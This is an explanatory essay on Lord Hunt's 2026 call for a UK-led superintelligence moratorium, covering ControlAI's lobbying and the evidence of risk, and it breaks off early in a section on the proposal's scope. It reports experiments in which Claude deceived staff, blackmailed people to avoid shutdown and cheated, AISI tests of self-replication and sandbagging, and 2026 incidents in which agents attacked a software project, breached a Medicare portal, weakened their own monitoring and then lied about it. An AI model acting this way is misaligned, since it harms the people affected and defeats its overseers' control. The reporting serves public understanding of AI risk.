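# Lord Hunt's call for a UK-led moratorium on superintelligence

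## Lord Hunt's article and the campaign behind it

In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords and a former minister, called on Britain to lead an international moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Lord Hunt wants governments to stop companies from building one until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely.

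Lord Hunt made the case for a moratorium in an opinion article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in Transformer, a newsletter on AI and its politics, between Monday 16 and Friday 20 February 2026. About three weeks earlier, he had opened a debate on the same subject in the House of Lords. The article says that policymakers are meeting at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi "this week". The Indian government had planned the summit for 16 to 20 February, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and later extended it by a day, according to Outlook Business's *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026). Transformer's editors listed the article among the week's pieces in their digest, *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, and corrected an error in that digest on 20 February, so the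 article had appeared by then.

The summit was an obvious occasion for the call, since it belonged to a series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people to attend. But hopes for a treaty were low. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, forecast little progress on international governance.

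### Lord Hunt

Philip Hunt, born in 1949, worked in hospital administration before entering politics. He joined the Oxford Regional Hospital Board in 1972, became administrator of an orthopaedic hospital two years later, and was later the first chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations. He entered the House of Lords as a life peer in 1997. Under Tony Blair he served as a whip and then as a junior health minister, and had a part in the law on embryo research. He resigned in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq.

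He was back in government by 2005. Under Gordon Brown he was deputy leader of the House of Lords from 2008 to 2010, while also holding ministerial posts in climate and energy. Keir Starmer made him an energy minister in July 2024, a post he left in May 2025. When the article came out, he had been a backbencher for nine months and was free to argue for a policy that was not the government's.

His background is in running hospitals and departments, and he does not claim technical expertise in AI. He relies on what others have said to argue that superintelligence is dangerous, so much of the article's first half consists of quotations and citations.

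### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are not superintelligent, though some of the companies that make them are trying to build superintelligence. The subtitle of Lord Hunt's article refers to a pause on "the world's most advanced AI models", which would include today's frontier models, but the article itself is about superintelligence. Editors commonly write subtitles, so the text is the better guide to what he wants.

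Lord Hunt uses "moratorium" and "prohibition" for the same thing. A moratorium is a halt to an activity until stated conditions are met, while a prohibition is a legal ban that may or may not come with conditions for lifting it. His usage is consistent because the prohibition he endorses has such conditions.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. It differs from misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that person wants. Lord Hunt raises both dangers in the article but bases his argument mainly on loss of control.

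### The Superintelligence Statement

Lord Hunt begins with what he calls a clarion call from late 2025. He means the Superintelligence Statement, released on 22 October by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The statement contains little else. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence slightly more loosely than the definition above, with "most" cognitive tasks in place of essentially all. The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026.

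The signatories were unusually varied. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Richard Branson, Stephen Fry, several evangelical leaders and an adviser on AI to the Pope. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose signatures are perhaps the most telling because a prohibition would bind their employers.

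About 800 prominent people formed the core of the list. Members of the public could add their names, and by the evening of the launch the institute counted more than 15,000 signatures. Within weeks there were close to 65,000. On 29 January 2026 Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 members of civil society had signed. This many signatures show that the idea has reached well beyond specialists, but they cannot establish the "strong public buy-in" that the statement requires, because the signatories are self-selected.

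The institute also released a poll of Americans on the same day. Of those asked, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the last figure to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because a respondent can dislike the absence of regulation and still be content for companies to pursue superintelligence under rules. The relevant figure for a moratorium is the 64%, which measures American opinion, not British opinion.

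Even the signatories did not agree on what to call their demand. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described it in its newsletter as a call for a superintelligence moratorium. The newsletter also reported the main criticism, made by the policy analyst Dean Ball and others, that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium, which would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a consensus statement is a way to get people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of a statement of about two dozen words, but it is less help to a legislator, who has to supply the details, and Lord Hunt adopted the statement largely unchanged.

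### ControlAI

Lord Hunt's article twice names one campaign group, the British nonprofit ControlAI, as part of the coalition for a prohibition. His connection with the group was closer than the article's readers would have gathered. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that he thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" when he opened the Lords debate of 29 January. He did not say what the support was. Baroness Foster also thanked the group. ControlAI describes itself, on a page about its work in Westminster, as advising on legislation, amendments and debates.

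ControlAI's aim goes as far as Lord Hunt's, and the group states it more bluntly. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, and two colleagues, Amadori and Alfour, write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that only an international prohibition on superintelligence can avert human extinction, and they set out their plan at length. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports the campaign, listed the group's proposals for UK law in the January debate: a ban on deliberate development of superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before a company deploys a system, and licences for advanced AI. ControlAI has drafted a bill based on these proposals and presented it to the Prime Minister's office.

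The statement that parliamentarians sign is much milder than Lord Hunt's proposal. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first says that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which boosts growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to deliver on its promise, made in Labour's 2024 manifesto, of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a moratorium, a prohibition or a treaty, so a Labour member can sign it without asking for more than the party had already offered voters. The number of signatories therefore measures concern about superintelligence rather than support for Lord Hunt's proposal.

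The campaign had more than 100 supporters from all the main parties in December 2025 and January 2026, and more than 125 by late July, when Ahmed (2026) reported on it for Fortune in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. By then, the public face of the campaign was Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP. She told Ahmed that success for her would be "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", together with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and some guardrails. A person can hold both her view and Lord Hunt's, but the two are in tension, which shows how wide a range of views the campaign includes.

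Miotti and his colleagues acknowledge that their method is close to a sales team's. Staff send cold emails to members, give in-person briefings to those who agree to meet, and end each meeting by asking for public support. They then count the results. A later target is the number of briefed members who go on to speak or write publicly about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, which was 21 in Britain when they described the method. The fullest figures for the British campaign come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. By their account, about three full-time advisers held more than 160 meetings with politicians in sixteen months and won over nearly half of those who were not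 already supporters. On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

lgonza rates this among the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history. The nearest comparison is with Zero Hour, a small group that has gathered 246 MPs and peers for a climate and nature bill since 2020, at about 45 a year. Against that ControlAI's 125 in sixteen months looks like twice the pace. But Zero Hour's total is for Westminster alone, and on the same footing ControlAI's rate comes to about 70 a year. That is still quick for a subject that hardly any British politician had raised before. Zero Hour, on the other hand, was asking for support for a particular bill.

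ControlAI relies on donations. In the Bundestag lobby register, where organisations that lobby the German parliament declare their finances, it lists gifts as its main source of funds for February to December 2025, a category that doesn't identify the donors. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that may lobby and need not publish its donors' names. It had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, and it now also works in Canada, Germany and the United States. Miotti and his colleagues want far more money. They think $50 million a year would give about a one in ten chance of an international ban, and $500 million about three in ten. In the LessWrong forum discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, readers pointed to a footnote in which the writers concede that the odds come mostly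 from "gut feeling". Another reader replied that people in that community always state their confidence this way. That is true, but a donor would be mistaken to think the figures came from a formal method.

Criticism of the lobbying itself has come mostly from people who share the worry about superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's strategy, argued early that year in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that other AI safety groups had for years avoided telling politicians plainly about extinction, and that 112 signatures proved them wrong. He also credited the campaign with two debates in the Lords that January. One was Lord Hunt's. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the other on 8 January with a question about a warning from MI5 (Hansard, 2026).

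A commenter under Alfour's post counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, out of 650, among the 112 signatories. He looked up five of them and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. He added that 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots and children on 3 February, so a few dozen signatures on a text critical of AI may not be hard to get. He also gave little weight to two debates, since the House holds several every working day. ControlAI's side replied that he had missed the point, because experts had predicted that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction at all, and more than a hundred had listened and signed. The signatures do refute that prediction, but they don't show how many signatories would use any political capital on the matter. By May the number of MPs had probably reached the mid-forties, judging by lgonza's remark that the Westminster supporters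 are split almost equally between the two Houses.

ControlAI was also accused of dishonesty. Before it settled on superintelligence, it had campaigned against deepfakes, and the LessWrong commentator Oliver Habryka called that campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the harm, and he guessed that the real motive was to slow AI down. Alfour denied this and pointed to what the campaign page had said about fraud and sexual abuse material, backed by a fuller report. But he had also written that the group took on such short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". When someone later accused the leadership of being "quite consistently deceptive" about extinction risk, Miotti answered with a list of articles, speeches and testimony from 2023 onwards in which he and his colleagues had discussed that risk openly. The list shows that they did not hide their main concern, but it is irrelevant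 to whether the deepfakes campaign exaggerated the harm.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that ControlAI also sponsors popular YouTube channels. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn about 8,000. Miotti cited a "massive awareness gap with the public" as the reason. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the wider movement of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, objects that the money flowing to both camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

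lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies in published records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The two figures are not directly comparable, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings are not published, and companies have ordinary reasons to see ministers. Still, ControlAI has three advisers in Westminster and is hardly the dominant influence on the government.

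### The argument, step by step

Lord Hunt does not number his steps, but the article has a clear order, and it goes as follows.

1. People who build AI, and bodies responsible for security, warn that humans could lose control of it. Lord Hunt quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the "almost unimaginable power" about to come into human hands. He cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service; the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks; and the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries.
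2. The companies will not stop by themselves. Each feels that it must hurry because its competitors are hurrying. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, and Lord Hunt sees no sign that the companies can or will arrange one.
3. Governments must therefore act. Their task is to build safeguards into the development of superintelligence, so that it goes ahead only in a safe and controllable way.
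4. No state gains from losing control. The military powers have a motive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. But their armed forces increasingly embed AI in their systems, and a power that races could lose command of its own weapons. Rivals thus have a common interest in an agreement.
5. States have made treaties in hard times. In the 1980s, under the threat of nuclear war, they concluded a landmark de-escalation treaty. (Lord Hunt does not name it; the American and Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles fits the description.) In the 1990s came the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. He grants that these agreements are imperfect and holds that they made the world safer.
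6. Britain is well placed to lead. It set standards for in vitro fertilisation, began the AI safety summits and founded AISI. It also helped to negotiate treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, land mines and the arms trade.
7. Leading need not cost growth. Britain can let beneficial uses of AI flourish and aim its rules at the most powerful models, which pose the greatest risks.

He concludes that Britain should work with international partners to shape the response to superintelligence.

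A Labour supporter of ControlAI had made much the same case in December 2025, two months before Lord Hunt's article, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. That article also describes Britain as "uniquely" placed, cites AISI as proof, and says the prohibition should hold "for the foreseeable future", a phrase that Lord Hunt uses twice. People briefed by the same group are likely to make similar arguments, and the likeness does not mean that anyone else wrote Lord Hunt's text. The December article is more definite about domestic law. It calls for a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the likely regulator.

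Lord Hunt is less specific. He does not define superintelligence, name a body to decide when the conditions have been met, or say how anyone would check that other countries were complying. He also asks for different things at different points in the article: a pause, a prohibition for the foreseeable future, safeguards under which development may continue, and targeted regulation of the most powerful models, which a government could adopt without halting any development.

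### How the speech of 29 January differs

Lord Hunt had made most of the same points in the Lords three weeks earlier, in a debate on what plans ministers had for an international moratorium. The minister who replied did not announce any. The article repeats much of Lord Hunt's wording from the debate almost unchanged.

Lord Hunt was gentler with the government in the speech than in the article. He told the House that he was "no Luddite", noted that Britain ranked third in the world for investment in AI, and congratulated ministers on a scheme to bring AI experts into public services with a million dollars from Meta. In the article he complains instead that nations "desperately compete" for the AI companies' investment. He also asked for less in the speech, urging ministers to "consider" building in safeguards and to start discussing an agreement with Britain's partners. By February he was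 calling an agreement "not only possible but necessary".

The article opens with the Superintelligence Statement, which Lord Hunt had not mentioned in his speech. It also takes from the statement the conditions for ending a moratorium, which the speech had lacked. The article adds references to MI5 and the International AI Safety Report, and lists more treaties that Britain had helped to negotiate than the speech did. In the Lords, he had said that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified both the nuclear treaty and the chemical weapons convention. The article corrects this by applying the figure only to the convention.

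However, one change turns a warning about misuse into what reads as a warning about loss of control. In the speech, Lord Hunt reported Amodei as warning that individuals might develop biological weapons able to kill millions or, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. In the article, he leaves out the biological weapons and says that "powerful AI" itself could destroy all life.

In January, Lord Hunt said of Hassabis's offer to back a conditional pause, "We should take him at his word," and counted some leaders of the AI industry among the coalition for action. In the article, he leaves the industry out of that coalition and uses the offer mainly to show that companies will not stop unless someone makes them.

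Lord Hunt discussed British embryo research at much greater length in the speech than in the article. Following a point Baroness Harding had made earlier that week, he described how the Warnock committee proposed a fourteen-day limit on experiments on human embryos when scientists could keep one alive for only two days. He added that the settled rules had given British researchers a competitive advantage, and that the same could happen with AI. In the article, he keeps only half a sentence on fertilisation standards, and his only claim about growth is that Britain need not sacrifice it.

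## Showing that the danger justifies a moratorium

A government that asked Parliament to stop companies from building superintelligence would have to explain why. Lord Hunt relies on warnings from AISI, the International AI Safety Report, Dario Amodei and the head of MI5. All four take loss of control seriously, but they are less certain about it than his article makes them sound, and Amodei considers a halt and rejects it.

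People disagree about how much certainty a moratorium needs. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. On that view, a government need only show that the risk is more than negligible. Amodei sets a higher standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He would support much stronger measures only if there were better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed in January 2026, and only once people understood the danger well enough to write rules against it. The Superintelligence Statement places the burden of proof on developers instead, so a government that adopted its test would only have to show that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence can be built safely. That is easier than persuading people that developers should carry the burden.

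### What Amodei wrote

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Lord Hunt quoted it in the Lords three days later. He accurately quotes the line about humanity being handed "almost unimaginable power", but he is inconsistent about the line on "destroying all life on earth", which his speech tied to biological weapons and his article to AI itself.

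Amodei was writing about mirror life. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like a glove, and the enzymes that break down biological material fit only one hand. An organism built from the mirror-image molecules might be indigestible to everything on earth. If it could reproduce, it might spread unchecked and crowd out all other life. A group of scientists warned of this in 2024 and thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that an AI model "far more capable than any we have today" might find a faster way to make them and help somebody do it.

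The speech was therefore closer to the original than the article was. Amodei opens that part of the essay by supposing that the problem of control has been solved and AI systems do what people ask, and the danger he then describes comes from those people. Lord Hunt also quotes him as describing systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner", but Amodei was describing people, and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million of them as an analogy for AI. This slip matters less, because Amodei defines powerful AI as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields.

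Lord Hunt didn't need the misplaced quotation. Elsewhere in the same essay Amodei discusses AI systems that turn on humanity without anyone telling them to. He starts from an argument that pessimists have made for at least twenty years:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different settings.
2. Gaining power helps with almost any goal.
3. The model therefore learns a general tendency to seek power.
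4. Once it is capable enough, it takes power from humans, and may destroy them in the process.

Amodei thinks that pessimists mistake this for a proof. In his experience, predictions about AI behaviour from first principles often fail. The argument also assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training selects among them. He accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which training produces strange behaviour that nobody intended, some of it persistent and some of it destructive, and the potential harm grows with the model's capability. He calls misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, "a real risk with a measurable probability", but denies that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable.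 Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the Lords on 8 January that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% (Hansard).

The evidence in the essay comes largely from experiments at Anthropic. In one, researchers gave the company's model Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and subverted Anthropic's staff. In another, they told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other major developers often did the same. In a third, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad character.

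Critics object that such experiments entrap the model by putting it in situations where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. His reply establishes that training can go wrong in ways developers do not foresee, but not how often or how badly it will.

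He also doubts that testing before release would catch the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

Amodei still opposes a moratorium. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because others would build what one company or one group of democracies gave up. He wants laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and test results, stricter rules if the evidence warrants them, and export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian states. He runs a company that a moratorium would stop, so his opposition deserves somewhat less weight. His admission that the product is dangerous is more credible for the same reason, although talk of almost unimaginable power also helps to advertise it.

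### The head of MI5 and the international report

Lord Hunt calls autonomous AI "one of the key concerns" of MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, but McCallum gave it only a few sentences near the end of his annual speech on 16 October 2025. The speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), was mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and he introduced AI as "one last risk". He discussed terrorists and hostile states that use AI, then MI5's own use of it to search images and messages, and finally "potential future risks" from systems that might evade human oversight and control.

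Wary of hype, he qualified even that, saying that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole a technological optimist. He concluded that AI may never mean harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He offered no evidence that the risk was growing and proposed no policy beyond having MI5, GCHQ and AISI think about it. The passage shows that a security service regards loss of control as worth planning for, but it doesn't add an independent estimate of the danger.

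*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a much fuller source. It reviews the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It came out on 3 February 2026, between Lord Hunt's speech and his article. The sentence he took from it describes what loss of control would be but not how likely it is.

Bengio and his colleagues write that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but that decisions made now will shape whether future systems do. They find too little evidence to say whether, or how, the abilities and tendencies of today's models would grow into such a risk. They also cannot say at what level of ability a government should make safeguards compulsory, and they make no policy recommendations. Bengio, who chaired the work, signed the Superintelligence Statement, but in his own name.

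Part of the report supports Lord Hunt's case better than the sentence he used. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to severe harm. They also note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If so, a lack of proof of danger is less reassuring than it would be for a medicine or an aircraft.

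Official opinion in Britain was much the same when Lord Hunt wrote. In a January 2026 briefing, the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, "if ever", AI systems would become a significant risk by doing so. The briefing also distinguishes an active loss of control, in which an AI system works against its overseers, from a passive one, in which people stop overseeing it. They might trust the system too much, find its decisions too fast and opaque to follow, or hand over tasks because their competitors have. Lord Hunt's article says little about passive loss of control, though this could happen without a hostile machine and perhaps without superintelligence.

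### What AISI measured

Lord Hunt's phrase "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates to 18 December 2025. AISI described this outcome as an uncertain worst case, but said its severity warranted close attention. It tested frontier models for abilities a system would need to escape control, but did not estimate the probability of that happening. By the time the report was published, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier models over two years.

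One of these abilities is self-replication, in which a model copies itself without being instructed to. AISI divides the process into stages. A model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, copy itself to the new machines, and keep its access to them. The institute has twenty tasks that are simplified versions of parts of this process, and has reported results for eleven. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

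The rise is steep, but the tasks are much easier than replicating in the real world. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and to persist. A real attempt would require a model to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to manage this in real conditions. It also cautions that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate in reality or that it would try.

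The AI Security Institute also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test and so hides what it can do. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To find out whether they also do it unprompted, the institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. The institute found no case in which a model reasoned in writing about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

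That result is only as reliable as the monitor, which relied on what the models wrote down. AISI had also tried detectors that read a model's internal activity. In small models, these worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors given only the written output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. In a larger model on a more complex task, both were less accurate, perhaps because an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate one. AISI accepts that models may have been sandbagging in ways it could not detect.

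Models were also becoming able to work alone for longer. In late 2023 they almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them. AISI warns against treating its results as a forecast. Up to the end of 2025, it found that abilities relevant to escaping control were improving quickly under simplified conditions, but there was no evidence yet that models would sandbag or replicate themselves spontaneously.

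### Incidents in 2026

Events in 2026 were relevant to whether models would work against human control without anyone prompting them to, a question AISI had left open.

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. AISI published its findings that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm had resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance does not explain what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested,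 which makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases closer to Lord Hunt's concern. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

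Some incidents reached people outside the industry. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

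These cases weaken the argument that dangerous behaviour appears only when researchers stage it, but they fall far short of catastrophe. The reported harm was small or absent, and people found out what had happened and kept control of the systems. Mythos 5 was running without safeguards that the public version of a model would normally have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that today's systems sometimes use their limited abilities to undermine control, but that the evidence concerns "specific component capabilities" and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

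Supporters of a moratorium can answer that they would expect small incidents to come first. The OpenAI cases help their argument most, because developers rely on monitoring to catch misbehaviour while it is still minor, and in these cases the agents weakened that monitoring. But it is still an inference that agents which overstep their instructions will lead to agents that humans cannot stop, and the strength of that inference depends on how capable the agents become.

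### What AI researchers expect

Lord Strasburger told the Lords that in a 2022 survey a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. He was evidently referring to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. The survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of those contacted. When asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48% of respondents, just short of a majority, gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%.

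His claim better fits the answers to another question in the same survey. AI Impacts asked a smaller group how likely humans were to go extinct, or to suffer a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, because they could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of that group answered 10% or more.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a larger survey of 2,778 respondents, conducted in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. "About half" would be a fair summary of both surveys, though it fits only the upper end of the range in the later one. In the 2023 survey, 68% also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, a result that nobody mentioned in the January debate. The two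 findings are compatible, since a person may expect a technology to turn out well and still think it has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster.

These percentages are opinions, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. Researchers who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting how those systems will affect society, and those who worry most may be more likely to answer a survey. The surveys do show that fear of extinction extends beyond a fringe of the profession. Lord Strasburger also cited a range of 5% to 20%, which he attributed to reviews of expert opinion without naming any.

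People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the remedy. Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives in the same debate, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10% and called that "pretty significant". He still opposed a one-sided moratorium because he was more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first.

### How near superintelligence is

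Ministers were non-committal about when superintelligence might arrive. On 26 January, the government told Lord Hunt that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later, according to Hansard, Lord Leong told the House that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years, although he had not said this. In the same exchange, the Conservative Lord Ranger of Northwood said that most experts predicted artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

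Lord Ranger's dates were not far from the 2023 survey's. Its respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. An estimate that shifts by thirteen years between one annual survey and the next is a poor basis for telling Parliament whether there is plenty of time.

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but disagrees with both about the danger. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, told the Lords in January that LeCun thinks language is only a small part of intelligence and the real world is complex and messy, so superintelligence is a long way off and developers will not reach it through large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Lord Tarassenko said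 this was a minority view. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, had said on 8 January that a growing number of experts thought such models would never reach human-level intelligence without some physical embodiment.

LeCun also argues that AI would be safe if it did arrive. As Amodei understands him, a machine trained to do what humans ask, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere to get a dangerous impulse from. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this. Agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary work, though nobody had asked them to, and whatever the cause is called, it need not have been a human-like impulse.

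His doubts about language models are harder to settle. Predictions that these models would soon stall have been wrong so far, and progress during 2026 was very fast. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That same month, a research system built on another Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing.

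Still, these achievements are in mathematics, code and other work done on a computer, where LeCun's point about the messiness of the physical world applies least. And an agent that fails on more than half of ordinary freelance projects does not outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Amodei argues that a system could be dangerous without a body, since it could operate existing robots and vehicles or pay people to act for it. If he is right, a machine could become uncontrollable even if it still lacked what LeCun says it lacks.

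Specialist forecasters now expect superintelligence much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups could draw on three more years of progress than the 2023 survey. However, both are small, and the AI Futures Project became known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives rapidly.

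If LeCun is right that superintelligence is many years away, companies would lose little in the meantime from a ban on building it, and diplomats would have time to negotiate. If the forecasters who expect it soon are right, the ban is urgent and would halt work that companies value enormously, but laws and treaties usually take longer to conclude than the time remaining. Doubts about timing are therefore mainly a reason not to rush. They become an objection to the ban itself if it also covers the research and models that might lead to superintelligence, because people would then give up benefits now to avert a danger that may be decades away.

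## Defining what must stop and when it may resume

The amount of current work a moratorium would halt depends on what it covers, and Lord Hunt names several targets. He refers to "superintelligence research" in his title and the most advanced models in his subtitle. In the text, he discusses both superintelligence itself and "targeted regulation" of the most powerful models.

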